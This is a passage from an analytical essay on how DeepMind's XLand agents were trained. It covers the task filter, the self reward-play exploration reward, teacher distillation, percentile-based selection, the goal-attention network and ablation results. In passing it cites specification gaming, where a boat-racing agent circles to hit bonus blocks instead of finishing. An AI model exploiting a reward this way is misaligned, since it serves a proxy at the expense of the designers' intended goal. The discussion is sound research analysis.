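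| Be near a sphere that rolls around | 200 to 350 in all ten | 80 in one, 0 in nine | 0 | 1.0 | 8 | Rejected by the third test |
| Hold a cube that a co-player also wants | 60 to 300 in nine, 470 in one | 0 in all ten | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | Rejected by the first test |

The filter rejects the task with the ridge because it requires the agent to succeed every time. This is surprising, since the agent succeeds in three attempts out of ten and averages 60 points, while the random policy scores nothing. Such a mixture of success and failure is useful for learning, and co-evolution would readily keep a world with this success rate. With the filter's thresholds, the agent would mostly practise tasks in which it already scores reliably, and learn to score sooner or for longer. It would have to learn to cross ridges in some easier task first.

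The last two rejections depend on a single lucky episode. Ten episodes are a small sample, so the filter often misjudges borderline tasks. If the agent really beats the random policy 95% of the time, the chance that it does so in all ten episodes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the filter would reject about 40% of such tasks. A larger sample would be more accurate, but testing each proposal already takes 20 episodes, and an accepted task gets only about 65 episodes of practice on average.

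These values would also work poorly at the start of training. An untrained agent acts much like the random policy, so it has at most a one-half chance of winning each comparison. Its chance of winning all ten is less than one in a thousand, so the filter would reject almost every task. Stooke and colleagues recognise the general problem that thresholds that help an agent at the start may stall it later. They therefore gave each agent its own thresholds, which population-based training adjusted over time.

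Another weakness is that two of the tests use fixed numbers of points, although the points available vary greatly between tasks. Suppose even a perfect player needs 500 timesteps to reach the sphere in a maze. Nobody can score more than about 400, so the first test will never treat the task as solved, and the agent may keep practising it long after it has nothing left to learn. In another task, the agent might score 500 where a perfect player would score 850. The filter would reject this task even though the agent could still improve a lot.

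The filter also measures how well the agent performs, not how fast it is learning. It treats an agent that has been stuck at 200 points for days the same as one that has just reached 200 and is still improving. Stooke and colleagues mention that the random policy could be replaced with an earlier version of the agent, so that the second test would pick out tasks where the agent has recently improved. In practice, they used the random policy.

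### How the mix of tasks changed

DeepMind's announcement describes the accepted tasks as "neither too hard nor too easy", and the tasks that qualify change as the agent improves. Stooke and colleagues tracked the mix of tasks over all five generations. From the third generation onwards, the co-players became much stronger on average, the games became more competitive, and the goals had fewer options. The number of predicates that had to change before the player could score also rose gradually. The third generation trained more on worlds with a wide spread of route lengths.

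The researchers fairly describe these trends as emergent, because nobody instructed the program to favour competitive games or strong co-players, but the form of the tests makes the direction unsurprising. In a completely competitive game with two players, at most one scores at each timestep, so their returns can't add up to more than 900. If they are evenly matched, neither can average more than 450. When both players have the same goal, each can score nearly 900. As the agent improves, a limit on high scores will therefore tend to remove cooperative games first and keep competitive games in which the co-player is strong enough to hold the score down. Goals with fewer options are harder to satisfy, so they should survive longer for the same reason.

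The filter and the growing pool of co-players could both have changed the mix of training tasks. Each new generation could train against the best agent from every earlier one, so stronger co-players were available whatever the filter did. The published curves are good evidence that the mix changed a lot in these runs, but they don't separate the two effects. They also show only one agent from each population, so they don't show how much the mix varied between agents.

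### What the filter leaves alone and what it decides

The filter doesn't change the goal reward or which behaviour is best in a given task, so it doesn't count as implicit specification under the first question of the test.

It does change how much practice each task gets. If Q(x) is the share of task x among the proposals and A(x) is the chance that the filter accepts it, and if accepted tasks get equal amounts of practice, its share of practice is

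P(x) = Q(x) × A(x) / Σ Q(y) × A(y)

where the sum runs over all proposed tasks y. Suppose that in half of the proposals the co-player wants the same cube as the agent for itself, and in the other half it has no interest in the cube. If the filter accepts 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the rival co-players end up in 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, of the practice. As with the hidden sphere at the fork, the best policy in training follows this mix. It treats a player that walks towards the cube as a probable rival, even though the generator proposed rivals only half the time.

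*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) analyzes this effect in general and calls it curriculum-induced covariate shift. A curriculum is a scheme for choosing what an agent trains on. If it makes some hidden fact about the environment more or less common in training than in use, the agent's estimates of that fact will be wrong. The paper compares a curriculum to a co-player that sets up the environment before each episode, which describes the XLand filter well. It also proposes a correction for the bias, SAMPLR, which requires the training program to have access to the environment's true settings.

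*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that this kind of shift doesn't occur for goals, because the agent observes them. An XLand agent that has mostly practised finding spheres won't misread a request to find a cube, since it can read its own goal. The bias applies to facts that the agent has to guess, such as a co-player's intentions and skill, or the location of an object it hasn't seen yet. The choice of goals still matters because the network's capacity is limited.

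An unbiased mix is harder to define for XLand, because SAMPLR corrects towards a true distribution and XLand doesn't have one. Stooke and colleagues wanted general ability and had no particular mix of tasks in mind. Even before filtering, their proposed games were far from a random sample, because they had deliberately raised the share of competitive ones. The agent's expectations about other players therefore depend partly on the filter and partly on the researchers' decision to spread games evenly over the range of competitiveness, neither of which is part of the reward.

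The filter may also teach the agent that something always needs to be changed. The third test rejects a task if the random policy averages at least 5 points, the illustrative threshold. This would exclude many tasks in which the goal is already satisfied at the start, because a random player usually takes more than five timesteps (less than a second) to undo it. An agent trained with this filter would get little practice at leaving a good situation alone. It would also rarely meet an impossible goal, since the second test accepts only tasks in which the agent has just scored. This does little harm within XLand, because an agent loses no points by trying and failing. A designer who wanted an agent to recognise an impossible task and stop would have to arrange for that separately.

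The generator's rules have a stronger effect than the filter's selection criteria because they hold in every training world. Stooke and colleagues note that the generator never produces an upper floor without a way up, or an area that a player can enter but not leave. In worlds that contain exactly one object of each combination of shape and colour, a player that has found a purple sphere never has to check whether it is the right one.

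In the training objective J, a world that breaks one of these rules has a share P(x) of zero. An agent that checks for traps before stepping down from a ledge gets no more reward in training than one that never checks, and it gets less if checking takes time. Training therefore slightly favours assuming that the agent can't get trapped, and the researchers later saw it fall into a chasm in a hand-written task. The rule against traps made sense for training, because a trapped player would learn very little for the rest of the episode. But the assumption was true only in the worlds the generator built, and more practice in those worlds could not have corrected it.

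## The documented design: exploration reward, teachers, selection and network

The task filter can select useful training tasks only for an agent that already scores in some tasks, and the goal reward does little to help a new agent reach that point. DeepMind's researchers therefore trained the first two of their five generations on a different reward. The later generations trained on the goal reward, but each began by imitating an agent from the previous generation.

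### Self reward-play

The exploration reward, which Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play, is

eₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

where rₜ is the goal reward at timestep t. The agent gets 1 point whenever its goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back, and nothing while the goal stays as it is. At every change, the training algorithm also sets the discount to 0, which cuts off all later rewards. What happens after a change therefore has no bearing on how the algorithm judges the actions that led to it, and the agent learns only to bring about the next change as soon as possible. A change 50 timesteps away is worth about 0.61 of a point.

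Suppose the goal is to be near the purple sphere, which means within 1 metre of it. The two rewards rank these three players in opposite orders:

| What the player does | Goal reward over the episode | Self reward-play over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Starts beside the sphere and stands still | 900 | 0 |
| Reaches the sphere at timestep 100 and stays | 801 | 1 |
| Reaches it at timestep 100, then crosses the 1-metre line every 5 timesteps | 401 | 161 |

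The goal reward favours getting to the sphere and staying there. Self reward-play favours stepping in and out for the rest of the episode.

Self reward-play rewards an agent even for undoing its own success. Stooke and colleagues' reason is that the policy doesn't observe the reward, so an agent that changes something in the world may turn a reward of 1 into 0 without knowing it. Under the goal reward, this risk discourages the agent from touching things. Suppose that, from what an agent can see, there is a 30% chance that its goal already holds. Moving a nearby object has a 90% chance of spoiling the goal if it holds, and a 5% chance of satisfying it if it doesn't. Under the goal reward, leaving the object alone gives an average of 0.3 points per timestep, while moving it gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.065. Under self reward-play, leaving the object alone gives nothing, while moving it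 gives an average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305 points.

Self reward-play also gives a beginner more practice, because an agent that has just undone its goal is only a step or two from satisfying it again. An agent that stumbles on the sphere once in an episode may get dozens of examples of how to reach it, most of them starting from close by, instead of the single example it would get under the goal reward.

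*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a forerunner of this idea, in which two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice changes the world, and Bob then has to undo what she did or, in another version, repeat it after the world resets. Bob loses reward for every timestep he takes, and Alice gains reward if he takes longer than she did. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob can't yet do, so the tasks get harder as he improves. In a corridor of 25 positions, a randomly moving Alice helped Bob at first but later held him back, because she never set him a long journey.

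Self reward-play uses one policy for both roles and removes Alice's incentive to set harder tasks. The agent earns as much for an easy change as for a hard one, so any increase in difficulty has to come from the generated games and the task filter.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues restrict their method to environments that an agent can almost fully reverse or that the program can reset. Self reward-play also assumes reversibility, but less strictly. If the agent satisfies its goal in a way that it can't undo, it gets one point and then nothing for the rest of the episode. Because the discount is 0 at the change, the agent has no incentive to avoid such a dead end. This does little harm in XLand, where the generator builds no traps and objects removed with a gadget return after 3 seconds. In a world with breakable objects, the same reward would train an agent to break things whenever that was the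 quickest way to satisfy or undo its goal.

Self reward-play clearly meets the test for implicit specification, because it changes which behaviour is best. This happens because the formula uses the absolute value of the change in reward, so the agent gets 2 points for satisfying the goal and then undoing it. The signed difference rₜ − rₜ₋₁ would be a kind of potential-based shaping, where the point for satisfying the goal and the penalty for undoing it cancel out.

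In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, another DeepMind group, count auxiliary rewards and the training environment as part of a task's specification. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. Its best policy was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, without needing to finish the race. The XLand researchers, by contrast, expected this kind of distortion. They note that self reward-play, by its construction, doesn't train agents to be competent, and they withdrew it after the second generation.

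### Teachers and co-players

At the end of each generation, the researchers picked the best agent and started a new population. For their first 4 billion steps, the new agents trained both to earn reward and to imitate that agent, their teacher. The imitation is called distillation. Those steps take about 22 hours at the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, and are 2% of the 200 billion steps that each agent in the final generation trained for.

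During distillation, the student plays and the training program compares its choices with the teacher's. At each timestep, a policy assigns probabilities to 2,100 possible actions, which are combinations of moving, turning, looking up or down, grabbing and using the gadget. The program measures the gap between the two policies with a loss, which is a quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = (1 − rₜ₋₁) × Σₐ T(a) × log[T(a) / π(a)]

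Here T(a) is the probability that the teacher gives to action a, and π(a) is the student's. The sum is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Suppose there are only two actions, "forward" and "back", and the teacher chooses forward 90% of the time. If the student chooses forward half the time, the sum is 0.37. The program multiplies this loss by 4 for the first 4 billion steps and by 0 afterwards. The first generation had no teacher.

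The factor (1 − rₜ₋₁) switches the imitation off whenever the previous timestep brought a reward. Stooke and colleagues wanted the teacher to help with exploration without being copied exactly. The switch is especially useful in the third generation, whose teacher had trained on self reward-play. Such a teacher tends to step away after reaching the sphere, and a student that copied this would lose about half of its goal reward. But while the player is outside the 1-metre range, both rewards favour getting to the sphere quickly. The student can therefore learn to reach the sphere from the teacher and to stay there from the goal reward.

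The two rewards don't match perfectly even in unrewarded states, because self reward-play doesn't depend on how long a success lasts. Suppose a goal can be met either by seeing a co-player or by having the black cube on the blue floor. If the co-player is about to disappear behind a wall, a glimpse of it gives a few points of goal reward, while moving the cube might give hundreds. A teacher trained on self reward-play would go for the glimpse if that was quicker. The student may learn this preference for quick successes, although it then has the remaining 98% of its training to correct it.

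Earlier research had found that starting again with new networks can make training faster and the final agent better, even when teacher and student learn the same task. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a 2021 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example from that research in which students ended up 42% ahead of agents trained without a teacher. Its author suggests that networks lose some of their ability to learn after long training, and that using a fresh network avoids this problem. Separate generations also let the researchers change the reward between generations, as they did after the second.

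The best agent of each generation also joined the pool of co-players. The pool began with a player that never moves and one that acts at random, and by the fifth generation it also held four trained agents. Two of these had trained on self reward-play, so they probably had peculiar habits, such as repeatedly picking up and dropping the purple sphere when their goal was to hold it. An agent could get the sphere from such a co-player by waiting nearby, but this would fail against a player that had learned to keep hold of it.

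Like the task filter, the pool is an implicit specification, because it shapes what the agent expects of co-players whose goals it can't see. Krakovna and colleagues observe that assumptions built into a task are often details the designer never thought of, and the habits of old co-players are a plausible example.

Distillation is harder to classify. While its weight is 4, the student does best by balancing reward against imitation of the teacher. Once the weight drops to 0, only the ordinary training objectives remain, so in the long run the teacher changes only how the student searches for good behaviour. But nothing corrects a habit copied from the teacher if it doesn't reduce reward, such as knocking a co-player's cube off a ledge on the way to the sphere. Every agent in the new population has the same teacher, so they may all share the habit, and selection among them would then do little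 to remove it.

### Selection for breadth

Population-based training needs a rule for deciding which of two agents is stronger. Average return across tasks is a poor measure because a task in which good players score 800 counts ten times as much as one in which they score 80. An average can also hide an agent's complete failure in some tasks. An agent's worst score is no better, because a single impossible task would give every agent 0.

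Stooke and colleagues first put the tasks on a common scale. For each goal, they divided an agent's score by the best score that any mixture of known agents could achieve, measuring both scores against the hardest co-players. They calculated this reference score from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching strategy. An agent that scores 60 where the reference is 120 has a normalised score of 50%, as does one that scores 400 where the reference is 800. During training, the reference could rise as better agents appeared. For the published test results, the researchers used a fixed set of reference agents, so a new agent could score above 100%.

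They then rank an agent's normalised scores from worst to best and read off the scores at certain percentiles. The invented example below has ten tasks, so the 10th percentile is the lowest score, the 20th is the second lowest and the 50th is the fifth lowest.

| Agent | Normalised scores | Average | Participation | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
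| Specialist | 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Generalist | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.43 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All-rounder with one weak task | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The researchers' full comparison uses every whole-number percentile from 0 to 50, but selection in generations 3 to 5 used only these three. One agent could replace another if it scored at least as high at all three and the sum of its scores was more than 1% higher. The generalist can therefore replace the specialist despite having a lower average. The specialist's five perfect scores don't help it because they lie above the median.

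The all-rounder can also replace the specialist, and the program would choose it over the generalist because its three scores add up to more, 1.1 against 0.9. Neither the generalist nor the all-rounder can replace the other, since each is ahead at one percentile. But at the end of these later generations, the researchers chose the agent with the highest 10th percentile as the teacher. Here that would be the generalist, even though it has the lowest average of the three.

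In generations 1 and 2, selection used only participation, the share of tasks in which an agent earns any reward at all. By this rule, an agent that touches the sphere for a single timestep in every task beats one that scores 800 points in 99% of tasks and nothing in the rest. The results followed the rule fairly closely:

| Best agent on the test tasks | Participation | 10th percentile | 50th percentile |
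|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation was already high after two generations and rose only a little afterwards, while the 10th percentile more than tripled. The reward, the selection rule, the teacher and the co-players all changed over that period, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one change.

The preference for breadth comes from the researchers' overall aim for the agent, which they turned into a rule by choosing the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. Someone who wanted the best possible hide and seek player would have chosen a different rule. The reward for a single task can't supply this preference, because it contains no information about how the agent does on other tasks or how much success on them should matter.

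DeepMind adds in its announcement that averaging would treat all tasks as equally interesting, which may not be true of generated tasks. This is a weaker argument for percentiles, because they also count each task once. Doubling the number of competitive games in this comparison would have given those games more influence on which agents survived.

The LessWrong essay explains why training on varied tasks may not by itself produce broad skills. It compares the agent to a military recruit who is good at half of the exercises and never improves at the other half, because the instructor keeps setting harder versions of the ones the recruit can do. The comparison fits the task filter, since an agent with narrow skills would mostly practise what it can already do. Selection works against this by comparing agents on a separate set of validation tasks, which includes those the filter would reject.

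The copying works as follows:

1. For the first 500 million steps, the program leaves all the agents alone.
2. After that, it looks for a possible replacement every 100 million steps, or about every half hour.
3. If it finds one, it copies the stronger agent's network, settings and current training tasks over the weaker agent's.
4. It gives each of the copied settings a 50% chance of a small random change.
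5. It doesn't replace the same agent again for at least 250 million steps.

The settings include the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, and the task filter's thresholds. Each mutation moves a and b, the limits on shares of attempts, up or down by 0.1, and multiplies or divides d, the winning margin, by 1.2.

The starting values were much looser than the illustrative ones used to discuss the filter. A score above 375 points counted as high, a was 1 and b was 0. The filter therefore rejected a task as too easy only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten attempts. The agent had to beat the random policy by the required margin only once, so a beginner could pass by luck. The filter also admitted tasks such as the narrow ridge, where the agent succeeds in three attempts out of ten.

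Selection could then tighten the filter. For example, a mutation might lower one agent's a from 1 to 0.9. That agent would stop practising tasks in which it scores high in nine attempts out of ten and spend the time on harder ones. If this improves its three percentiles, the program copies its threshold to other agents. Otherwise, the threshold will probably disappear from the population. The researchers didn't need to know the best threshold in advance, but they did choose the percentiles used to judge it.

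Selection changes the mix of practice tasks, through the thresholds and the copied task sets, but not the best behaviour for a given goal. It can also conflict with the training objective J, which is an average, by replacing a specialist with a generalist whose average return is lower. This makes selection an implicit specification, and a deliberate one, since the researchers wrote down the preference before turning it into a rule.

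### The goal-attention network

The last addition is the network itself. Its designers built the structure of XLand's goals into it, in a component they call the goal-attention module. At each timestep, the network works in four stages:

1. An image-processing network and a memory condense what the agent has seen so far in the episode. This part doesn't receive the goal.
2. A predictor estimates whether each predicate in the goal is true at that moment.
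3. The goal-attention module queries the memory once for the full goal and once for each option. Each query produces an internal state and an estimate of the return the agent would get by pursuing only that option, or the full goal, until the end of the episode.
4. The module mixes these internal states, giving much more weight to those with higher estimates, and the policy chooses an action from the mixture.

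Each state's weight is proportional to exp(v / 0.1), where v is its rescaled estimated return. If the estimates are 0.8 for the full goal, 1.0 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, the weights are about 12%, 88% and less than 1%, so the agent acts almost as if the first option were its whole goal. An additional loss pulls the estimate for the full goal towards the estimate for the mixture. This helps the agent improve its policy if the first option really is worth more than its current behaviour. Because the memory doesn't depend on the goal, the module can evaluate each option without reprocessing the whole episode.

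Stooke and colleagues base this design on a theorem that they call value consistency. Let V*(g) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve with goal g, if the world, the co-players and their goals stay the same. Stated correctly, the theorem is

V*(g with an option removed) ≤ V*(g) ≤ V*(g with a requirement removed)

The printed version appears to reverse one of its conditions. In it, the upper bound comes from a goal with at least as many requirements in each option as g, and the proof in the appendix repeats this. But adding a requirement can never raise a goal's value. For example, every timestep that earns reward under "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere" also earns reward under "hold the purple sphere", so no policy can earn more under the stricter goal.

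The mistake doesn't affect the network, which relies only on the part about options, the rule that a goal is worth at least as much as its best option. A goal can be worth more because, for example, if the purple sphere is near but about to roll away and a yellow pyramid becomes reachable later, a player with both options can score from one and then the other. The network's estimates are encouraged but not forced to follow the rule. In the trained agent, they followed it about 90% of the time for goals with more than one option.

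The LessWrong essay's author objects that "or" is built into the network, which has a separate copy of the goal-attention unit for each option. This makes it less impressive that the agent can switch options when circumstances change. The author also notes that the network can't take a goal in the form "(A or B) and (C or D)". A reader replied that the same goal can be written as four options, "A and C", "A and D", "B and C" and "B and D". That is logically correct, but the test goals have at most three options, so XLand's results don't show how well the agent would handle the rewritten version. The author answered that the main concern was how much of the grammar the designers had supplied, not the network's lack of expressiveness. This is a fair reason to give the training less credit for the agent's ability to weigh alternatives.

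#### Predicate labels

The predictor in stage 2 learns from labels. During training, the simulator supplies the correct true-or-false value of every predicate in the agent's goal. An auxiliary loss, which is an extra training objective that is not a reward, penalises wrong predictions. The researchers added this loss to the others without adjusting its weight.

These labels carry much more information than the goal reward. If the goal is to bring three pairs of objects together, the labels are "true, true, false" for a player that has managed two pairs and "false, false, false" for one that has done nothing, although both get a reward of 0. An episode of 900 timesteps produces 2,700 such labels, even if the player never scores. The network can therefore learn from the labels what it looks like for two objects to be within 1 metre of each other, long before the agent satisfies the whole goal.

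In that sense, the labels are a denser training signal, but they differ from reward shaping. A shaping reward would give the player credit for bringing the second pair together. The auxiliary loss doesn't favour any arrangement of the objects, since correctly predicting "false" three times does as well as correctly predicting "true" three times. It trains the network to recognise the parts of a goal, but the agent still needs reward to learn which actions achieve them, so a beginner that never scores would remain stuck even with a perfect predictor.

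The essay's author writes that the labels feel "like cheating", and that they would be impossible if goals came in a sufficiently rich language. Whether the labels are cheating depends on the claim at issue. Stooke and colleagues wanted capable agents, and using what the simulator already knows is a sensible way to get them. But the labels count against describing XLand as learning from the goal reward alone, even in the later generations, which no longer used self reward-play. The agent also keeps using the predictions after training, because its goal-attention module takes them as an input. The limit on goal language is real. A simulator can check "near" at every timestep with very little computation, but for a goal such as "tidy the room", someone would first have to list the conditions and find a way to check each one.

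#### The value estimate that sees the reward

The network's remaining advantage is a separate estimate of future reward, which takes the previous timestep's reward as an input. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to a better return than this estimate, so a noisy estimate slows learning. For example, a player scores at 0.95 metres from the sphere but not at 1.05 metres, although the two images look nearly the same. An estimate based only on the images would be too low in the first case and too high in the second, but the previous reward helps the network distinguish them.

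Another loss pulls this estimate and the goal-attention module's own estimate towards each other. The module never receives the reward, so it has to learn to recognise success from what the agent observes. Stooke and colleagues found evidence that it did, because they could tell from a simplified map of the module's internal states whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80% (guessing would give 50%). The same method couldn't identify when the network had every predicate in the goal right, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. They conclude that the agent mainly keeps track of the option it is following. This fits the module's design, although the map might have missed information the network held in another form.

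Neither the labels nor the extra value estimate changes the mix of tasks or which behaviour earns the most reward, so by the test they are aids to learning. So is the goal-attention module, as long as the agent plays goals like those it practised. The module has more influence on unfamiliar goals, where behaviour depends on how the network generalises. It makes it easy for an agent to commit to the option with the highest estimate and mostly ignore the others. This is a good habit in XLand, where every option earns the same single point, but it would be a worse one if the person setting the goal regarded one of the options as a last resort.

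## Removal experiments: which additions made learning work

To find out how much each addition to the goal reward mattered, Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove a component and measure how much performance drops. The team ran these separately for agents that started from scratch and agents that had a teacher. They also kept an old generation running alongside a new one and gave the finished agent extra practice on single tasks.

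### Starting from scratch

The early ablation covers the stage when a new agent must find its first rewards. The agents had no teacher and played with a varied pool of co-players. The researchers measured participation, the share of tasks in which an agent earns any reward. With both the task filter and self reward-play, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. Those steps took nearly four days of computing and equal 8% of the training each agent in the final generation received.

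The researchers then removed three aids: the filter, the rule that sets the discount to 0 whenever the goal changes state, and self reward-play as a whole. Each removal reduced participation substantially. Without any of them, the agent learned no meaningful policy.

The paper doesn't make clear whether each addition was removed separately from the full method or the removals were cumulative. If they were cumulative, no agent had the filter without self reward-play, so the experiment can't show how much a new agent would learn with the filter alone. Comparing the full method with the version that had none of the additions is easier. Both used the same goal reward and kinds of task, but only the agents trained with the additions learned to play.

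Stooke and colleagues don't explain why the zero discount matters so much, but some arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose an agent can satisfy its goal either in 10 timesteps, with no way to undo it, or in 50 timesteps, after which it can undo the change and repeat it every 5 timesteps. With the zero discount, only the next change counts, so the quick way is worth 0.90 and the slow way 0.61. With the ordinary discount of 0.99, the quick way is still worth 0.90, but the slow way is worth about 12. The ordinary discount would therefore teach the agent to look for changes it can repeat, even though participation requires only one timestep of success.

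The failure without any aids also bears on whether a wide range of tasks makes reward shaping unnecessary by including some that a beginner can score on by luck. To learn, a beginner needs tasks in which it sometimes scores and its own actions make the difference. The generator does produce easy goals, such as keeping three pairs of objects apart, but a beginner scores on these almost whatever it does, so it learns very little from the reward. If, say, one proposed task in fifty meets both conditions, an agent without the filter gets 320 million useful steps out of 16 billion.

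Even these agents probably had more help than the goal reward. Stooke and colleagues list only the filter and self reward-play as removed, so the agents presumably kept the goal-attention network and the predicate labels that train it. If so, the labels weren't enough for an untrained agent to start learning. The agents might also have begun to learn with more training, since the experiment was much shorter than a full training run.

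### Learning with a teacher

The later ablation resembles the third generation. The agents trained on the goal reward, and for the first 4 billion steps they also imitated a teacher that had trained on self reward-play. Imitation covered a fifth of each agent's 20 billion training steps, compared with a fiftieth in the final generation. The researchers measured the 10th percentile of normalised scores, which shows how an agent does on its weaker tasks.

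| What the researchers removed | What they used instead | Loss at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Eight agents with a simple sweep of settings | About 20% |
| Population-based training and the goal-attention network | The same sweep, with a simpler network | About 30% more |
| The task filter | Unfiltered tasks from the generator | About 65% |

Removing the filter lowered the score most. If the full method scores 100, an agent without the filter scores about 35, and the best agent without population-based training scores about 80. Also replacing the network lowers that 80 by a further 30%, to 50 if the percentage refers to the original score or 56 if it refers to the remaining score. The paper doesn't specify which.

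The three losses add up to 115%, so they can't be shares of a single total. They overlap partly because the additions depend on one another. Population-based training adjusts the filter's thresholds along with a few learning settings. Without the filter, it has only those settings left to adjust, and without population-based training, the thresholds don't adapt as the agent improves. The researchers also replaced the network only in a version that already lacked population-based training, so the 30% is the network's contribution to that version alone.

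The 20% figure for population-based training compares the best agents. Without it, the researchers could still pick the best of eight agents at the end, so the loss reflects the copying and adjusting during training, not the benefit of having several agents to choose from. The experiment was also short for a method that works gradually. With a check every 100 million steps, the program had about 195 chances to replace an agent, compared with nearly 2,000 over the 200 billion steps of the final generation, so the effect could be larger in a full run.

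An agent trained without the filter still kept about a third of its score, whereas agents that started from scratch without any aids learned nothing useful. The most likely reason is the teacher, which could show its students how to reach rewards they would rarely have found alone. But teachers in the main experiment had trained with the filter. If that was also true here, even the students without the filter benefited from it indirectly.

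The published curves show the median agent in each population, with a shaded band from the worst agent to the best. This band doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment. When agents copy one another, one agent's early discovery may spread through the population, keeping the band narrow even though another run might have turned out differently. Luck is unlikely to explain a 65% loss or a complete failure to learn, but it could more plausibly explain some of the 20% loss without population-based training.

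### Progress over five generations

Between generations 2 and 5 of the main experiment, the best agent's normalised score rose from 23% to 82% at the 10th percentile and from 79% to 112% at the median. Participation, the share of test tasks in which the agent scored at all, rose from 91% to 95%. It could hardly rise further because about 5% of the tasks were impossible, and the generation 2 agent already scored in about 96% of the possible ones.

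That agent had trained only on self reward-play, which explains how it could score in almost every task and still play many of them badly. Stooke and colleagues report that generation 3 quickly overtook it, which they attribute to the return to the goal reward. The early ablation shows self reward-play at its best because it measures participation, which self reward-play was designed to improve.

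A median above 100% means that the agent did better than the fixed set of reference agents, not that it beat the maximum possible score. If the best mixture of reference agents averages 500 points on a goal and the new agent averages 560, its normalised score is 112%, even though a perfect player might average 800.

The reference agents were not especially strong. They came from earlier phases of the project and included a player that never moves, one that acts at random, and agents trained on simpler tasks, such as goals with a single predicate. The final agent's normalised scores were highest in competitive games, on goals with many predicates but few options, and on goals about two objects, such as bringing a sphere near a pyramid. Stooke and colleagues conclude that their agents improved most in the hardest parts of the game space. This may be true, but a reference agent trained only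 on single-predicate goals will do badly when a goal has three, which makes any new agent look better by comparison.

Small differences between figures also mean little, since a chart in DeepMind's announcement gives the final generation a participation of 94% and a median of 110%, slightly below the paper's figures.

Each generation had more total training behind it than the last, so the improvement might have come from longer training alone. To test this, the researchers kept training generation 4 after choosing its best agent as the teacher for generation 5, and compared the two generations' 10th-percentile performance from that point on. Generation 5 pulled ahead with the same amount of additional training, both in its best agent and on average.

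This is good evidence that starting again was better than carrying on, at least in this run. It doesn't show why, because generation 5 had new networks and a teacher, and could also train against the best agent of generation 4 as an extra co-player. A fairer test of the teacher would have been to start another population with new networks and the same co-players, but no teacher to imitate.

### Extra training on a single task

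The researchers tested how quickly the finished agent could improve at one hand-written task. After 100 million steps of extra training, it reached 77% of the maximum, against at least 9% for fresh agents. This extra training, called fine-tuning, used the goal reward without the task filter, population-based training or adjustment of settings. The 100 million steps amount to about 111,000 episodes, or five months of play at normal speed.

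Before the fine-tuning, the finished agent already averaged 39%. These percentages are out of 900 points, but even a perfect player usually needs some time to reach its goal, so the scores are higher as shares of the best possible score. Without any extra training, the finished agent averaged 65% on the full set of 42 hand-written tasks, so the tasks in this comparison were probably harder for it than most.

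Stooke and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved scores by an average of 340%, which seems inconsistent with a rise from 39% to 77%. They probably averaged the percentage improvements in the separate tasks. A few tasks with low starting scores can dominate such an average, because a rise from 20 points to 400 is an improvement of 1,900%, while a rise from 600 to 800 is an improvement of only 33%. The rise from 39% to 77% gives a better idea of the size of the effect.

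One task requires the agent to lead a co-player onto a floor of a particular colour. The co-player follows the agent, so the agent only has to walk there itself. The finished agent started with a score of zero, like most of the fresh agents, and had no shaping reward to guide it, but after 30 minutes of fine-tuning it succeeded consistently. It could already walk around and find floors, so it probably led the co-player to the right place by accident now and then, which gave the training algorithm something to reinforce.

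The fine-tuning results are the paper's best evidence that the goal reward can be enough to teach a single task, as long as the agent's existing behaviour sometimes earns it. They are much weaker evidence about untrained agents, because the finished agent had already trained for 2,000 times as many steps as a fresh one, counting only its own generation. The researchers didn't try training a fresh agent on one task for billions of steps, or giving it self reward-play. In the paper, most agents trained from scratch failed within 30 minutes, but their average of 9% means that some earned rewards. DeepMind therefore went too far in announcing that such agents "cannot learn these tasks at all".

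### The conditions side by side

The experiments can be arranged by how many tasks the agent trained on and how much help it had:

| Training | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One task, goal reward, no additions to the training process | 100 million | No reward in most tasks, and at least 9% of the maximum on average |
| Many tasks, goal reward, no filter or self reward-play | About 16 billion | No meaningful policy |
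| Many tasks, with the filter and self reward-play | 16 billion | Scores in 84% of tasks |
| Many tasks, with all the additions, over five generations | 200 billion in the last generation | Scores in 95% of test tasks, and averages 39% of the maximum on the fine-tuning tasks |
| The same finished agent, then one task with the goal reward | A further 100 million | 77% of the maximum on average |

The rows cover experiments that differ in length and in what the researchers measured, so most can't be compared directly. The second and third rows are the most comparable because they come from a single experiment. Training on many tasks instead of one did not by itself solve the problem of sparse reward, but combining the filter with self reward-play solved it, at least well enough for an agent to score in most tasks.

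Both of these additions also implicitly specify how the agent should behave, so the help that beginners needed most favored some behaviors over others. The goal-attention network mainly helps the agent learn, and the agent could apparently learn without it, though less well.

Several experiments that would have helped to answer the main question are missing from the paper:

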